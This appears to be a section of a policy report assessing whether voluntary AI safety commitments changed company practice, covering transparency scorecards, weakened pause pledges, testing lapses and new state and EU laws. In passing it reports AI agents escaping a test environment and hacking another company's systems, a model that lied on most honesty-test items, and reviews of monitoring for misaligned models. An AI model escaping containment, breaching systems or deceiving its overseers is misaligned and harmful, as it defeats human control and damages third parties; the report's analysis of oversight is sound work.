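Reduced cooperation explains some of the rest. Of the companies Stanford contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to use what information they could find. A company that stops submitting reports loses points for any information it had disclosed only in those reports.

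At least one company clearly became less transparent, whatever the criteria. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an AI developer that sells mainly to businesses, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The average score rose from 37 to 58 between October 2023 and May 2024, on the same indicators. Companies did become more open, but largely because Stanford researchers had begun asking them for reports, in which they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without that context, the rise could be mistaken for an effect of the White House commitments.

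Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety testing. IBM earned the highest score in the series, 95, although it has published no safety framework for severe risks. Many of its points come from subjects, such as training data, that the White House and Seoul commitments barely cover.

### No baseline for the White House commitments

None of the four scorecards existed before companies signed the first commitments in July 2023. The Transparency Index comes closest to a baseline from before the commitments, because its first edition appeared three months later and included every July signatory except Microsoft. However, the researchers scored disclosure, not testing.

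Five of those signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) appear in all three editions, as does AI21 Labs, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. AI21 rose from 25 points to 66, which shows that a company can become much more transparent without a pledge to a government. Meta and OpenAI, which signed both sets of commitments, fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two. This doesn't show that pledges reduce openness, since AI21 is a single company in a different market, and companies that sell mainly to businesses tend to score well.

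The AI Safety Index began six months after the Seoul summit, too late to measure what companies did before signing. It can still be used to compare signatories with non-signatories, since seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition signed at Seoul and two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not.

| Group | Average overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| All seven Seoul signatories | 1.45 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | 0.67 |
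| The four signatories with no safety framework before Seoul (Meta, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai) | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, companies that signed scored 0.78 points higher than those that didn't. The gap shrinks to 0.13 without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already published safety frameworks before the summit. Given how far DeepSeek's score moved within a year, a gap of 0.13 between such small groups is not evidence that signing raised scores.

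Signatories and non-signatories also differ by country, since both non-signatories are Chinese. In 2025 the institute cautioned that it grades self-governance and information sharing, which are less common practices among Chinese companies, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. Comparing only Chinese companies removes this problem but leaves one signatory, Z.ai. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.87 for Alibaba and 0.47 for DeepSeek, so signing made no visible difference between Z.ai and Alibaba.

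Alibaba and DeepSeek also release models whose weights anyone can download, which makes some safeguards harder to maintain. Both signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, so neither is free of commitments. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the Seoul commitments are one of the 37 indicators and reviewers gave companies without a safety framework a little credit for signing commitments of this kind. Mistral, a European signatory, nevertheless came last, behind Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments.

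### Objections from companies and critics

Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index's method penalises open models. It said business customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy these models, and can add the safety controls they need. It also said outsiders can scrutinise open models, while a few closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

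The complaint is partly justified, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and a developer can hardly do that once people have downloaded the weights. But the developer of an open model can still test it for dangerous capabilities, or invite outsiders to do so, before release, so openness is a weak excuse for Mistral's F in risk assessment. Mistral also finished near the bottom of the Transparency Index, in which open developers scored higher than closed ones on average. Stanford did not count Mistral among the index's five open developers, so the flagship model it scored was apparently closed.

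Axios raised a different concern, that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of its panel share its worries. Some of the indicators support this criticism. A company could do well on two of them without testing anything, by endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and by answering the institute's own survey.

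The institute replies that its reviewers have no conflicts of interest and grade against fixed standards, and it publishes the evidence they used. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether one or two reviewers lowered a company's grade. A harsh panel would probably lower all the companies' grades more than it would change their ranking. The same three companies also led Wang and colleagues' scorecard, which used a different method. The Index is therefore better evidence that these companies do more than their rivals than that they deserve a C+.

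Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. If he is right, the effect of the pledges is harder to measure, because the scorecard may have caused part of any improvement since 2024.

### What an assessor can see from inside

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. Companies that disclose little can therefore look worse than they are, as the replies to the Brennan Center suggested. The institute also says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

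A scorecard can also credit a safeguard that has an undisclosed gap. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in the report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Index's panel had named Anthropic's filters among the industry's constructive efforts. The lapse ended before the Index's evidence deadline in June, but the panel could not have known of it from the public record.

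The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

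Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report and, because of examples missing from the public version, judged the company's monitoring of its models to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had withheld specific weaknesses partly so that future models would not learn about them from their training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it left readers of the public version without some of the best evidence against the monitoring, so a scorecard that relied on that version would have given Anthropic too much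 credit.

METR later had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds of this kind. An outside grader can check whether a company has published one, but can't easily check whether a model has crossed it.

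In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with inside access could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but without the same access they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

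Assessments of this kind are also too new to show a trend. METR ran its first multi-company pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside those companies could act against their developers' wishes. The report provides a baseline for judging what these four companies do from 2026 onwards, but evaluators cannot go back and inspect the companies as they were in July 2023.

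## Pause pledges weakened and safety frameworks made law, 2025 to 2026

The claim that governments only codified existing practice holds only if companies would have continued that practice anyway. From early 2025, the leading developers gave reason to doubt this by rewriting promises they had made. The Future of Life Institute's panel found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which also contain a pause pledge.

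### Old and new wording at four companies

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or release of a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable (2023 to 2025) | A duty to delay in two scenarios only (February 2026) | Their progress and safeguards decide whether the duty applies |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", counting safeguards (December 2023) | No release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk (April 2025) | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
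| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready in time (May 2024) | Release once an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe (2025) | Google's use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk (February 2025) | Apply a set of listed measures in that situation (April 2026) | The old trigger ignored dangers that rival models also posed, and the new one is broader |

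OpenAI and Google DeepMind still make release depend on safeguards, but both added exceptions. OpenAI attached conditions to its exception, including that it would publicly announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's.

Meta's revision made its promise to stop development less explicit, but it also tightened part of the policy. In *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. The matching sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* omits those words and refers only to the listed measures. Those measures may include stopping, so the promise has not necessarily disappeared. Meta also broadened the framework's coverage from models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe to those that would "substantially contribute" to one, which it probably would not have done if it only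 wanted to loosen its policy.

### Anthropic's conditions for a delay

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic's pledge had allowed exceptions from the start. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version onwards, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

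Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, replaced strict requirements that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless with modest ones that it raises if competitors are careful or far behind. Whatever others do, Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The policy now only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing model weights.

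The remaining duties to delay concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. They apply in two scenarios:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
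2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to such a model, and one competitor has convincing safeguards while the other has almost none. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic gives roughly this situation as its reason for the change. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

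Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests were too imprecise to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a laboratory trial of whether they gave real help took so long that stronger models arrived before it finished. Anthropic also said that federal politics had turned against regulation and that the highest security levels might be impossible for one company to reach.

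In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, because crossing a threshold could force an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if his account is right, a strict pause pledge can make a company's test results less trustworthy, because the company runs the tests itself and may have to slow down if they find dangerous abilities.

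Later versions have not restored the old promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not commit to pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### Breach or permitted revision?

The Seoul text supports both readings. It allows companies' approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs to "evolve" if they publish their reasons. The pause pledge is in the fourth paragraph, so on a literal reading companies may revise it too. The copy archived by AGORA also lets them define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which could include what rivals have already released.

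Critics can reply that companies "commit not to develop or deploy" a model whose risk they cannot bring below the threshold. Permission to change how they keep that promise does not naturally include permission to drop it, or the promise would never have bound anyone. The thresholds also concern risks "posed by a model or system", not just the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could go ahead even if it judged the industry's overall risk to be high, partly on the argument that its own contribution was small. It would have to publish that reasoning and, where the argument played a major role, get approval from its board and the trust that helps govern it.

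People who had relied on Anthropic's own policy had a separate complaint. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, but he accepted responsibility for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader replied to the LessWrong copy that, on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

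Anthropic has a stronger case than its critics on the wording of the Seoul text, because it explained the change at length. Meta's case is weaker. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", which describes the revision as a whole but gives no reason for removing an explicit promise to stop. The critics have the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose. Governments presumably asked for a pause pledge because they expected it to matter when pausing became expensive, and a company that can rewrite the pledge at that point has promised very little.

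The strongest evidence of a breach concerns xAI. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher counters that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. Unless the framework already exempted coding models, the Seoul clause on evolving approaches does not excuse the release, because xAI had not announced a change to its rule beforehand.

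### Late reports and shorter tests

Companies also fell short of promises they had left in place. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

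The parliamentarians had a fair complaint that the delay went against the purpose of the promise, because people used the model for three weeks before outsiders had the information to judge its risks. It is less clear that Google broke the promise. The Seoul text calls for public transparency and the White House text calls for reports on significant releases, but neither states how soon after a release a company must publish. The delay also doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

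Shorter testing is more direct evidence of what developers did in practice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, whereas earlier testers had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automated tests, which is plausible, since thousands of questions can be run overnight. But automation helps least with discoveries like those the GPT-4 tester described, where an expert slowly works out what to ask.

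In October 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It downgraded the self-copying threshold as well. In 2023, a model reaching that threshold could have halted training, but now it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In the same update Anthropic disclosed two small lapses: its latest evaluations had been three days late, and some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

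Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026 that are harder to settle:

- **OpenAI** classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, which on critics' reading of its framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
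- **Google** released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material gain in performance. Google first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said it had run additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects was the model behind the update.

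In both cases the company interpreted its own rule, and no outside body could overrule it before release. Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have declared any company in breach of its Seoul commitments.

### What a pledge without a penalty can hold in place

When there is no fine, a company that breaks a pledge mainly risks its reputation with staff, customers and officials. That risk was sometimes enough. Anthropic says its policy led it to build the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It also says the burden of these safeguards was reasonable. Anthropic therefore kept the policy while compliance was manageable, and rewrote it when the next level looked too burdensome. Downs and colleagues' theory of treaties predicts this pattern.

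But dropping a commitment did not always end the practice. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lowered none of the company's existing safeguards. Version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations, but two months later Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because of its cyber abilities.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

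The delay weakens the argument that only a pledge can make a company stop. It is also some evidence against the view that any pause would ruin a company commercially, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, though six weeks is short and one day's trading proves little. Outside pressure may have mattered as much as conviction. Days before the company's stock market debut that month, a coalition of critics declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of the debut.

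Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the field must slow down, but calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic decided on its own delay, chose its length and can end it. Outsiders have no rule from which to predict whether the company will do the same next year.

The third premise of the codification claim therefore holds only in part. Leading companies would very probably have continued some testing without government pledges, because they kept testing even where they had removed the promise to do so. But they cut back on long test periods, prompt reports and readiness to stop despite the White House and Seoul commitments. Those commitments may have slowed the cutbacks, but nobody can measure by how much.

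### What the new laws require

Governments had meanwhile begun to turn safety frameworks into legal duties. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, and companies that refuse to sign must show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

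California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
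|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025, with fines scheduled from 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Company sends it to the EU's AI Office | Company publishes it and must follow it | Company publishes it and must follow it |
| Testing | Company's own tests and, with exceptions, independent external ones | Company publishes a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, including any role for outsiders | Similar to California |
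| Stopping | Company goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable | No rule | No rule |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

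The duty to have a framework is the clearest case of codification. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but does not set the thresholds. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the new requirement was to "comply with" their frameworks. The EU Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached, according to METR's comparison. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel was still urging Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds quantitative or measurable.

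Other duties go beyond what companies had pledged, such as reporting accidents to a government by a deadline, which neither the White House nor the Seoul text required. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. Its deadline for publishing risk assessments closes the gap that the Gemini 2.5 Pro case exposed. The EU Code roughly restores, for its signatories, the pause pledges that the four companies had weakened, though each company still makes the first judgement about whether its risks are acceptable. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed it.

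### Codified practice in its first year

California's SB 53 has already shown the limits of requiring companies to follow rules they write themselves, since this also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. When Anthropic removed its pause pledge two months later, it was changing a voluntary document, and the compliance framework did not prevent the change.

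The $1 million fine is also small. Anthropic would take in that much in about half an hour at the revenue of nearly $20 billion a year that Gallagher cites for early 2026. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that turnover would be $600 million, a much stronger incentive to follow a framework.

SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under the law. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its author, Scott Wiener, said after the hack that Newsom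 should have accepted it.

California then used other powers, opening an investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November it sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). In the suit, the state also calls the attack foreseeable and accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

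The suit is weak evidence that the new law has force, because its claims are allegations and Johnson's account does not connect it to SB 53. It does show that a government can punish careless testing without a special AI statute. The suit also concerns a danger that the earlier pledges largely did not cover. They called for companies to test dangerous models but gave no detail on how to contain them during the tests.

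### Who gets the credit for the new frameworks?

From mid-2025 onwards, companies had at least two reasons to publish or expand a framework: the Seoul pledge and the law. xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline but in the same month that the EU's duties began. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching American and European deadlines. Anthropic presents its new risk reports as a voluntary improvement, but Williams and Freund consider the information in them broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code already require. Crediting all of these changes to the Seoul pledge would therefore overstate its effect, because the law also contributed to them.

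Supporters of the pledges can answer that the pledges helped produce the laws. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. The company has an interest in saying so, but Gallagher, one of its critics, largely agrees, arguing that legislators could pass a bill only by working with the industry's existing approach. California's experience is consistent with this, since Newsom rejected the broader of two bills and signed the one that stayed close to what leading companies already published.

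This argument is stronger for the frameworks than for the government pledges. Legislators could have copied the three frameworks that predate the Seoul announcement. The EU had also agreed on the AI Act, including its duties for the most capable models, before the summit. Seoul probably helped spread the practice. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, most of the large American developers had a framework, partly because they had promised one, so they could hardly say the law required something impossible.

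The influence may continue to spread. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that under SB 53 companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims, and that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. If the Seoul pledge helped make that model acceptable, its added effect includes some of the duties that companies in three states now face or soon will, as well as some of their freedom to decide what to promise in their frameworks.
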